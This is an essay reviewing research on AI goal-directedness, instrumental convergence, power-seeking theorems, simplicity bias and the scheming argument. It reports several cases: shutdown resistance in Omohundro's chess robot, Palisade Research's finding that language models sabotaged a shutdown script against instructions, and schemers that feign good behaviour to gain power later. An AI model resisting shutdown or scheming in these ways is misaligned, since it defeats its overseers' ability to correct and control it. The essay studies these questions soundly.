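A goal is useful in a summary only if it is much shorter than a full description of the behaviour it accounts for. "It wants to win at chess" is short enough, because those few words, together with the rules and a slow search, can replace a tablebase with trillions of entries. The claim that every capable agent pursues a *simple* goal is therefore substantive, but the coherence argument doesn't support it.

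Other considerations might suggest that capable agents pursue simple goals. Shah expects an agent to be goal-directed if it contains an explicit utility function, because a function that is written out has to be fairly simple. Bales mentions that simple functions may be easier to compute, or that successful agents may tend to favour simplicity. These suggestions concern how people or training processes might build agents, and none of them follows from the agents being capable. A commenter on the essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* distinguishes two kinds of coherence. One system may be coherent because it has a single narrow aim, and another because a very broad utility function covers almost everything it does, but only the first is easy to summarise.

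### Does simplicity find the right goal?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out an agent's goal from its behaviour, assuming it has one. This is hard when the agent makes mistakes, because any choice could reflect either what the agent wants or a failure to get it. Choosing the simplest combination of wants and mistakes that fits the behaviour, as Occam's razor suggests, may not solve this problem.

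Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity alone is not enough to identify what an irrational agent wants. They divide an agent's policy into a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if the planner turns that reward function into the agent's policy.

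Suppose Sam chooses fruit over cake at breakfast and lunch, but cake over fruit after work and at parties. Three odd pairs of a planner and a reward fit his choices perfectly. The first combines a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest reward, with a reward copied from Sam's choices. The second combines a *perverse* planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, with the negative of that reward. The third has a planner that ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of Sam's choices, so the reward can be zero everywhere. The table gives the rewards for fruit and cake, in that order.

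| Situation | Sam's choice | Greedy planner | Perverse planner | Fixed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | Fruit | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lunch | Fruit | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After work | Cake | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Party | Cake | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the first pair, Sam is perfectly rational and wants exactly what he gets. In the second, he always does what he likes least. In the third, he wants nothing. Most people would reject all three and say that Sam wants to eat healthily but gives in when he is tired or among friends.

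Mindermann and Armstrong show that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible answer:

1. Feeding a pair's reward to its planner produces the policy, and this takes only a short program. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each odd pair can be built from the policy by another short program. The greedy one needs a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, plus a loop that finds the highest reward. The perverse one needs two extra minus signs. The fixed one only needs the policy and a zero.
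3. So all three are about as simple as any pair that fits.

The sensible pair can't be much shorter than them, and it may be much longer. In Sam's case the reward is short, since it is 1 for fruit and 0 for cake everywhere. But the planner has to specify when he gives in, which takes as much information as the list of his choices, and the reward adds to that length.

If we reverse both the reward and the planner in the sensible pair, we get a Sam who wants cake at every meal but fails to take it at breakfast and lunch. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that reversing any pair in this way changes its complexity very little, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

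A machine designed to help Sam will act differently depending on which pair it uses. With the first, it will bring him what he already chooses. With the second, it will bring cake for breakfast and fruit to the party. With the third, anything it brings will do. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a theorem that for any policy the helper adopts, there is some reward function by which it does at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

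They prove that the odd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, given a programming language that can express the short steps above. They admit that a rigged language could give the sensible pair the shortest code. They only conjecture that sensible accounts of real people are longer, and support this by noting how much detail such an account would need. For instance, an irrelevant number that people have just seen affects how much they will pay for things, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of the effect in each case. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so someone has to decide whose judgement to follow.

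One critic thinks the argument proves too much. A physical theory also has two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions, and the same trick could put everything into one part and nothing into the other. Yet physicists seem able to separate the two. One possible answer is that physicists, too, rely on more than simplicity when they decide what counts as a law.

People do often agree about what somebody like Sam wants. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they recommend building a few into machines and learning the rest from data. One might be that people sincerely regret choices that go against what they want. If Sam regrets the cake the next morning and never regrets the fruit, that is evidence against all three odd pairs and the mirror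 image. In terms of the earlier discussion of languages, such assumptions are part of the interpreter that lets people say "he gives in when he's tired" in so few words.

The theorem matters little for prediction in familiar situations. All the pairs predict Sam's four choices equally well, and Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* stresses that predicting people is a different task from working out their preferences. But the pairs make different predictions if Sam gets better at acting on his wants. The greedy Sam will carry on as before, the one with weak willpower will start eating fruit at parties, and the perverse one will reverse every choice. So to predict what an agent will do as it becomes more capable, an observer needs to know which goal it has, and the agent's present behaviour doesn't settle that, even with Occam's razor.

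### Agents and devices

Before asking which goal an agent has, we can ask whether it is useful to describe it in terms of goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's ideas about this into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. One treats the system as a *device*, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an *agent*, which chooses actions that serve a goal.

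A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device than as an agent. If we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, and Newton's laws give the curve directly. A thermostat can be described either way, since "if it's too cold, turn on the heating" is about as short as "keep the room near this temperature". The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is very short, while the description of it as a device is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

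To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. Under the agent explanation, the triangle wants one of the balloons and usually takes the best step towards it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, which is then updated using Bayes' rule. The table gives the results as the number of bits each explanation needs to encode the path, including the bits needed to work out which rule or goal applies.

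| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Follows the walls | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon | 121 | 104 |
| Changes its target on the way | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random | 204 | 208 |

Describing the straight path takes about ten bits fewer if the triangle is treated as an agent rather than a device, so the odds that it is an agent are roughly 900 to 1. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 were enough, but a goal still explained it better than a device did. For the path where the target changes, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent explanation that allows goals to change. Without that version, the path would have taken 133 bits to describe and looked more like a device's.

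With four directions to choose from, listing a path move by move takes two bits per step. The random path had 100 steps, so its list takes 200 bits, and neither explanation is a summary. The circular path had 25 steps, so its list takes 50 bits. The device explanation nearly halves this, while the agent explanation makes it longer. This is a good answer to Shah's construction. We can always invent a goal for a robot that runs in circles, but here a goal has to save bits to count as a summary.

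The results depend on which rules and goals are included. Someone watching the triangle follow the walls might say that it wants to avoid bumping into them, but the only goals on the list were balloons. Adding that goal could change the result. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective, because it depends on what the observer already knows. They also note that if the device explanation could use any program at all, it could include the planning method itself. Describing an agent as a device would then take only a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watched. They suggest also penalising explanations for computing time, which would give a device explanation that includes planning a much larger penalty.

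### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. In its example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it wants cheese but sometimes fails to get it needs about 0.72 bits to record each choice, while an observer who treats its choices as coin tosses needs 1 bit. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.28 bits (0.19 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0.

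The score doesn't change if we multiply the utility function by a constant, and it is zero for anything the system can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, so the measure can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, the same problem Mindermann and Armstrong found. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

Their measure doesn't penalise longer utility functions. If every possible function were allowed, including Shah's, every agent that doesn't act randomly would get the highest score. To avoid this, the observer has to restrict the functions beforehand, for example to those that depend on whether the mouse gets the cheese and not on which way it moves.

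*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways of generating a policy at random. One picks a policy directly. The other picks a random reward function, then a policy that comes close to maximising it. The score is the policy's probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Sam has 16 possible policies, so each has a probability of 1/16 under the first method. If a quarter of the reward functions led to his policy, it would score 4. But if we gave each of his eight possible choices its own random reward, all 16 policies would be equally likely under both methods, and each would score 1. Rewards of this kind can explain any policy equally well, so the fact that they can explain Sam's does not raise its score.

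A system may also fail because it lacks the ability to succeed, not because it isn't trying. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

(agent's score − random score) / (best score within its abilities − random score).

Suppose an agent has to build a tower from blocks. Random actions would produce 10 cm, the agent's abilities would allow 60 cm, and it builds 40 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.6, because it achieves 30 cm of the possible 50 cm improvement over random actions. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 by doing its best. The hard part is estimating the agent's abilities, and a score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated them.

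*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on grids where it had to move to a goal square. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always fetched the key and reached the goal.

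The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. "It goes to the goal square" therefore summarises the model's behaviour very well, and adding "and it is drawn to keys" would account for many of its errors. Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. They argue that researchers should check behaviour against this kind of evidence, because a system with a bad goal might behave well whenever that serves its purposes.

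*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that this project is mistaken and that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The measures above do depend on an observer's choices, such as which goals to consider. But description length also depends on a choice of language, and it is still useful once people agree on one. A goal that predicts most of what a system does is worth knowing about, even if another observer would describe the system differently.

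### What behaviour can settle about new situations

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far we can predict what an AI system will do in one setting from watching it in another. They generously assume that the agent knows the true effects of its decisions in the setting where we observe it, always picks the decision it believes is best, and has a goal that we can measure. We don't know what it believes about how the rest of the world works.

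They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if we can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if we can rule out all but one. In their main example, a medical AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. Types 1 and 4 have one blood pressure level, A, and the rest have another, B. The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts everyone at level A. The table shows which treatments would make each type healthy. Its last two columns give two sets of beliefs about what would happen to patients on the second drug.

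| Type | Usual level | Works at usual level | At level A, first beliefs | At level A, second beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 1 | Neither | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | A | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | B | Neither | 1 | 0 |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything anyone has observed. Under the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so the system will choose treatment 1. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it will choose treatment 0. We can't tell from its past decisions which treatment it will choose, even though it is perfectly competent and we know its goal exactly.

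Nobody has seen types 2, 3 and 5 at level A. Among the patients usually at level A, treatment 1 helps one more type than treatment 0. If treatment 1 also helped all three of the other types and treatment 0 helped none of them, its overall advantage would be 80 percentage points. If treatment 0 helped all three and treatment 1 helped none, treatment 1 would be 40 points worse overall. Past behaviour narrows treatment 1's possible advantage from ±100 points to between −40 and +80, so either treatment could still be better.

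An agent's choices are easier to predict in more familiar situations. Suppose 90% of patients had been at level A all along, and treatment 1 had helped an extra 30% of all patients through its effects on that group. Even if it did as badly as possible for the remaining 10%, it would still be 20 percentage points ahead, so we could be sure that the agent would choose it. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that if the agent knows something has changed, but nobody can say how, its past behaviour doesn't let us rule out any decision.

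Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the system's beliefs about the familiar setting can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the range in the medical example becomes −55 to +88 points. If the system pursues its own idea of health and we know nothing about how that relates to the health we measure, the range returns to ±100 points.

Some of an agent's beliefs are even harder to infer from its behaviour. Under one definition, a decision is fair if it would have turned out equally well for the same person had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with an agent believing its decisions are fair in this sense, but that no behaviour can show that it believes they are even close to fair. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer. In the medical example, treatment 1 makes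 60% of patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 40% healthy. From these figures, we can infer that the system believes treatment 1 harms at most 40% of patients, where a patient is harmed if treatment 0 would have made them healthy and treatment 1 doesn't.

These limits are consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues on recovering an agent's model of the world from its choices. In that theorem, the observer can give the agent many different goals and see how it pursues each one, whereas here the observer only watches it pursue a single goal. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several settings also narrows the range. In the medical example, we could find out which treatment the system prefers by letting it treat some patients who take the second drug, but we would first have to realise that the drug might matter.

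## Do agents with different goals end up acting alike?

If agents with very different goals behave in similar ways, observers may not need to know an agent's goal to summarise its behaviour. Most people would accept a pay rise, for example, whatever they plan to spend it on. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. It is the best-known candidate for a simple pattern that all capable agents share.

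In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro listed tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them. Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect those goals from change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will try to stop them. It will also try to break into other machines and copy itself.

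*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combines a similar list with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very capable agent will want what people want. But Bostrom thinks we can still predict some of its intermediate goals, though he notes exceptions to each.

| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
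|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | A copy can do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals would work towards those | Changing a goal would win other agents' trust |
| Better thinking | The agent makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The same materials produce more of what it wants | Developing the technology costs more than it saves |
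| More resources | They are useful for almost any goal | Competitors already hold them |

Sea squirts are an exception to the rule that agents with different goals tend to seek better thinking. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit an agent's demand for resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has no better use for the resources.

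### A fork with three endings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem that formalises part of this reasoning. Suppose, for example, that an agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one end state and the right path leads to a choice of two. The agent will stay in its end state for ever and cares only about the reward there. We draw the three rewards independently from the same distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is on the right two times in three. If there were ten end states on the right, the best one would be there ten times in eleven.

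Turner and colleagues don't need to assume a particular distribution. Suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 10. There are six ways to assign them to the three end states, and four of them put the 10 on the right. Whatever the rewards are, swapping the left reward with the reward of one fixed end state on the right turns any assignment that makes the left path best into one that makes the right path best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so those that favour the left can't outnumber those that favour the right. The same argument works whenever the options along one path include a relabelled copy of all the options along the other.

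In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown if it can reach other states where it could also stay. In the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings within reach. So staying alive is the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

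The *power* of a state here means, roughly, the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over possible goals. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a single end state has a power of 1/2. A choice between two end states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards, and a choice among three has a power of 3/4.

An agent's best move sometimes leads to a position with less power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a case where one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to one with power 2/3, but the first move is optimal only one time in three. For example, suppose a traveller can reach three towns from a junction, while a village station is on the direct route to two of them. The junction offers more choice, but a traveller who is equally likely to prefer any of the towns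 should go through the village two times in three.

The theorem assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a world with finitely many states, and it gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent is patient. At the fork, an agent that cared only about the reward at its next step would be equally likely to go either way, if the next states' rewards came from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to less perfect agents. They also conjecture, but haven't proved, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

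### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Bostrom argues that because some things would help most agents achieve their goals, most agents will probably pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first.

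Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are unknown, and treats how much she wants each possible world as an independent random draw. He allows for Sia to care about how she reaches an outcome, which much of the earlier formal work, including that of Turner and colleagues, does not. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to turn humanity into raw materials. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings her more resources.

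Gallow does find some biases when there are more acts or several steps. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. The expected utility of an unpredictable act is an average over many worlds, and averages of independent draws tend to fall near the middle, so such an act is less often the best of several. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of each being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

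Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or change her desires, after which she is certain to choose the first prize. Keeping them lets her pick whichever of two worlds she now prefers, while changing them leads to only one. If each of the three worlds is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three, as at the fork.

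*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems to work better as an objection to calling the agent irrational than to predicting that agents will preserve their goals. Before the change, an agent that wants paperclips can still foresee that changing its goal would mean fewer paperclips.

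Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance that she will turn down the first. This is close to Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it shows a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers her the same choice again if she survives. All else equal, if she commits to a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play, because most of the possible plans begin with playing. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices, since other agents create new decisions for her to make.

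Gallow's treatment of resources relies on the questionable assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are independent. If they were, learning that she likes a world with a million paperclips would not help us predict whether she would like one with two million. Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly, and this is much of the reason why resources are useful.

### When power is the default

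In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that agents maximise expected utility, that every outcome is equally likely to get any given utility, and that no utility function is ruled out in advance. Tarsney doesn't assume that desires are independent. Power is defined as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes.

If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, because it loses nothing and gains for some goals. If the position also offers an improvement on everything the agent could do in the other, whatever its goals, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Money or computing power might provide such an improvement. Tarsney points out that the agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position. This is his answer to Gallow's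 complaint that the thesis becomes trivial when we define power as the ability to achieve one's ends.

The argument gives some reason to expect agents with different goals to favour survival. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, and a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. The argument also applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore.

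But few real choices are like this, because most options close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney shows that comparing such options by counting what each allows can fail. Suppose an agent can take one lottery on the left or choose between two on the right. The table gives each outcome's chances out of six.

| Lottery | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 2 | 1 |
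| Right, first choice | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Right, second choice | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The right offers a relabelled copy of the left lottery, plus an extra lottery. But C is equally likely in every lottery, so agents that prefer A to B go left and agents that prefer B to A go right. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone right anyway, so the odds of going left or right stay even.

Tarsney concludes that no notion of power that works as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. When power doesn't rank two options, we need to know something about the agent's goals to predict which it will choose. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have to give up very little of what it wants. Assuming that agents seek power may therefore be little help in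 predicting most everyday choices, but more help in predicting the rare ones that worry AI safety researchers most.

### How many ways are there to be switched off?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that describing shutdown differently can reverse the theorem's prediction. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. In the fork example, if we replace the left end state with ten such states, the best of the twelve end states is on the left ten times in twelve. By the same reasoning, most agents should now go to Dreamland.

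Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that a sensible agent would see little difference between dreams. Thorstad sympathises with this reply but thinks it gives up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. Just as description length depends on the language used, the answer here depends on how finely we divide up the world. Tarsney's argument for survival is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends on whether one position includes everything another offers, so adding more dreams makes no difference if the agent doesn't care which one it has.

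Thorstad also rejects the equal weighting of goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives to these outcomes would make him prefer robbery, but this doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of reassigning his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. He thinks the same applies to a capable system with reasonably good training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but think it may be hard to avoid ones that encourage harmful power-seeking.

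In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a partial answer by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training and assuming that the agent learns one of these at random. Training rewards put few limits on the rewards for states the agent has never visited, so the swapping argument still applies to those states. They proved that, under these assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But training may favour some of the goals that fit its rewards over others.

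Even if agents tend to seek power, they may not seek much of it. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So he thinks the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs a much stronger premise than Bostrom's.

### What the pattern lets us predict

Suppose the fork has one end state on the left and ten on the right, and all eleven are equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The rule "it goes right" is correct ten times in eleven, so recording which way the agent goes takes about 0.44 bits on average instead of 1. But if it goes right, we need another 3.32 bits to record which of the ten end states it chooses. The full record takes 3.46 bits on average, the same as recording one of eleven equally likely end states directly. The rule therefore summarises the agent's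 first step well but doesn't shorten the record of which end state it reaches.

Bostrom accepts this limit. He thinks we can predict that a superintelligent agent will pursue the convergent goals, but not which actions it will take to achieve them. If its designers make the agent prefer the left end state, even the prediction about its first step will be wrong.

The theorems describe ideal agents, so they need to be tested on trained ones. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act.

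In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that a script would shut down their computer. Some models sabotaged the script even when instructed not to interfere with it, and in some set-ups the rate of sabotage reached 97%. The rate varied with how clearly the instruction was worded and where it appeared in the prompt.

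We would expect this from an agent that avoids shutdown to finish its task. But training that rewards finished tasks could also teach a model to remove any obstacle, without reasoning about survival. The models also all had the same kind of task. To test convergence directly, researchers would need to give otherwise similar agents very different goals and see whether they behaved alike.

Trained agents can also pursue an intermediate goal when it no longer helps them. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes still fetched the key when there was no door to open. No theorem about optimal policies would predict this, but someone who knew how often keys had been useful during training might predict it.

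## Does a preference for simplicity in training produce simple dispositions?

We usually can't tell from training alone which rule an agent has learned. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run right" both earned full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran right. To predict what an agent will do in new situations, we need to know which of the rules that fit its training it is likely to have learned. Many researchers think neural networks have a *simplicity bias*, meaning that they tend to learn the simpler rules.

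### Why networks favour simple functions

A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of these numbers can produce the same behaviour. For example, if one part of the network has no effect on the output, the parameters in that part can take almost any value without changing the behaviour.

Computer programs show why training might favour simple functions. Some computers ignore whatever comes after a program's instruction to stop. Among all the 100-bit programs for such a computer, a function that needs only 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 programs compute it. A function that needs 90 bits leaves 10 free, so only about 1,000 programs compute it. A program picked at random is therefore 2^70 times as likely to compute the 20-bit function as the 90-bit one, even though nobody built in a preference for simplicity.

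Networks aren't programs, so researchers had to check whether they behave the same way. In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman asked why networks with far more parameters than data points don't memorise the data and fail on everything else. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis reported that networks with random parameters mostly compute simple functions. But the three researchers couldn't vary this bias much, so some other property might have explained why networks learn well.

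Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the bias towards simplicity to see what would happen. They studied functions that take seven binary digits and return a single binary digit. There are 128 possible inputs, and therefore 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. They set the parameters of a small network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs in a row and estimated how far a compression method could shorten them.

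In the ordinary network, the chance of getting a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so these effects cancelled and the network was about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. A slightly weaker bias would have made complex functions more likely overall. If the chance had halved only with every second bit, the 100-bit functions together would have been 2^25 (about 34 million) times as likely as the 50-bit ones.

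Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the network with the ordinary bias made many fewer mistakes than the one with the weakened bias, and the function it found was typically simpler than the target. On very complex targets, both did badly. The weakened bias still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the huge number of complex ones.

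The team could also predict fairly well how complex the learned functions would be, using only the training data and how often each function appeared under random settings. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed similar patterns.

This is good evidence that ordinary networks start out with a strong preference for simple functions. But it comes from small networks that sort inputs into classes, and Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that training adds. "Simple" here means that a compression method can shorten the list of the network's answers, and a person might still be unable to say what the rule is.

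### When a simple rule beats an accurate one

A preference for simplicity can even favour a rule that fits the data less well. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result from *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of learning in systems such as neural networks. After n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

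nℓ + λ log n,

where ℓ is the solution's average error per example and λ measures its complexity. Suppose an intended solution has an error lower by 0.01 than a cruder one, but a λ higher by 10. The learner will prefer the crude solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and the intended one after that. If the crude solution is "do what looks good" and the intended one is "do what is good", a perfectly labelled set of examples could still produce the wrong disposition.

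The first term grows faster than the second, so accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity if the two solutions perform differently on the training data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. It predicts that they should start with simple policies that do badly and move in steps to complex policies that do well, and agents trained in a small grid world did so. On this account, simplicity bias explains the behaviour of a half-trained agent better than that of a very capable one. It still matters in the case of the coin, where no amount of the same kind of training would have separated the two rules.

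### From simple functions to simple goals

Some researchers fear that simplicity bias will give capable AI systems simple and dangerous goals. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, analysed a version of this argument in 2022. He pictured a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a method of planning and a goal. If the first two are the same in every candidate, training that favours simplicity will produce the model with the simplest goal that earns a high reward. Human values are complicated, so a model that pursues them needs a complicated goal. A *schemer*, meaning a model that behaves well in training to gain power later, could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would serve nearly all of them. Training could therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal.

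In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument and separated two meanings of "simple". Suppose a town has a thousand murder suspects, half of them men. "The murderer is a man" takes one bit of evidence to establish, and "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes several. Calling the first hypothesis simpler in this sense just means that it is more probable, so Carlsmith calls this *trivial simplicity*. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent measure, such as program length, are more probable. There may be very many possible schemers, which could make "training produces a schemer" simple in the trivial sense, but any particular schemer wouldn't necessarily have a shorter program than a model with the intended goal.

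Carlsmith then asks how many bits a simple goal would save. A model has to understand honesty to do well in training, whatever its own goal is, so its goal only has to point to a concept the model already has. If the concepts were in a numbered list, with the intended goal at number 12,634 and a goal that a schemer could use among the first hundred, pointing to the intended goal would take about 14 bits and pointing to the other would take at most 7. Even with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, a pointer would take at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

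Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith finds it most plausible that simple algorithms do well because they free parameters for other uses, in which case 50 spare parameters would help very little. But if each extra bit halves the chance that a network learns a given function, as it did in Mingard's small networks, 50 bits make a difference of about 10^15, and even 7 bits make the schemer 128 times as likely. Nobody has shown that a bit used to specify a goal matters as much as a bit in the lists of 128 answers those networks learned. A schemer also has to reason about when to behave and when to stop, and that reasoning could easily outweigh the saving.

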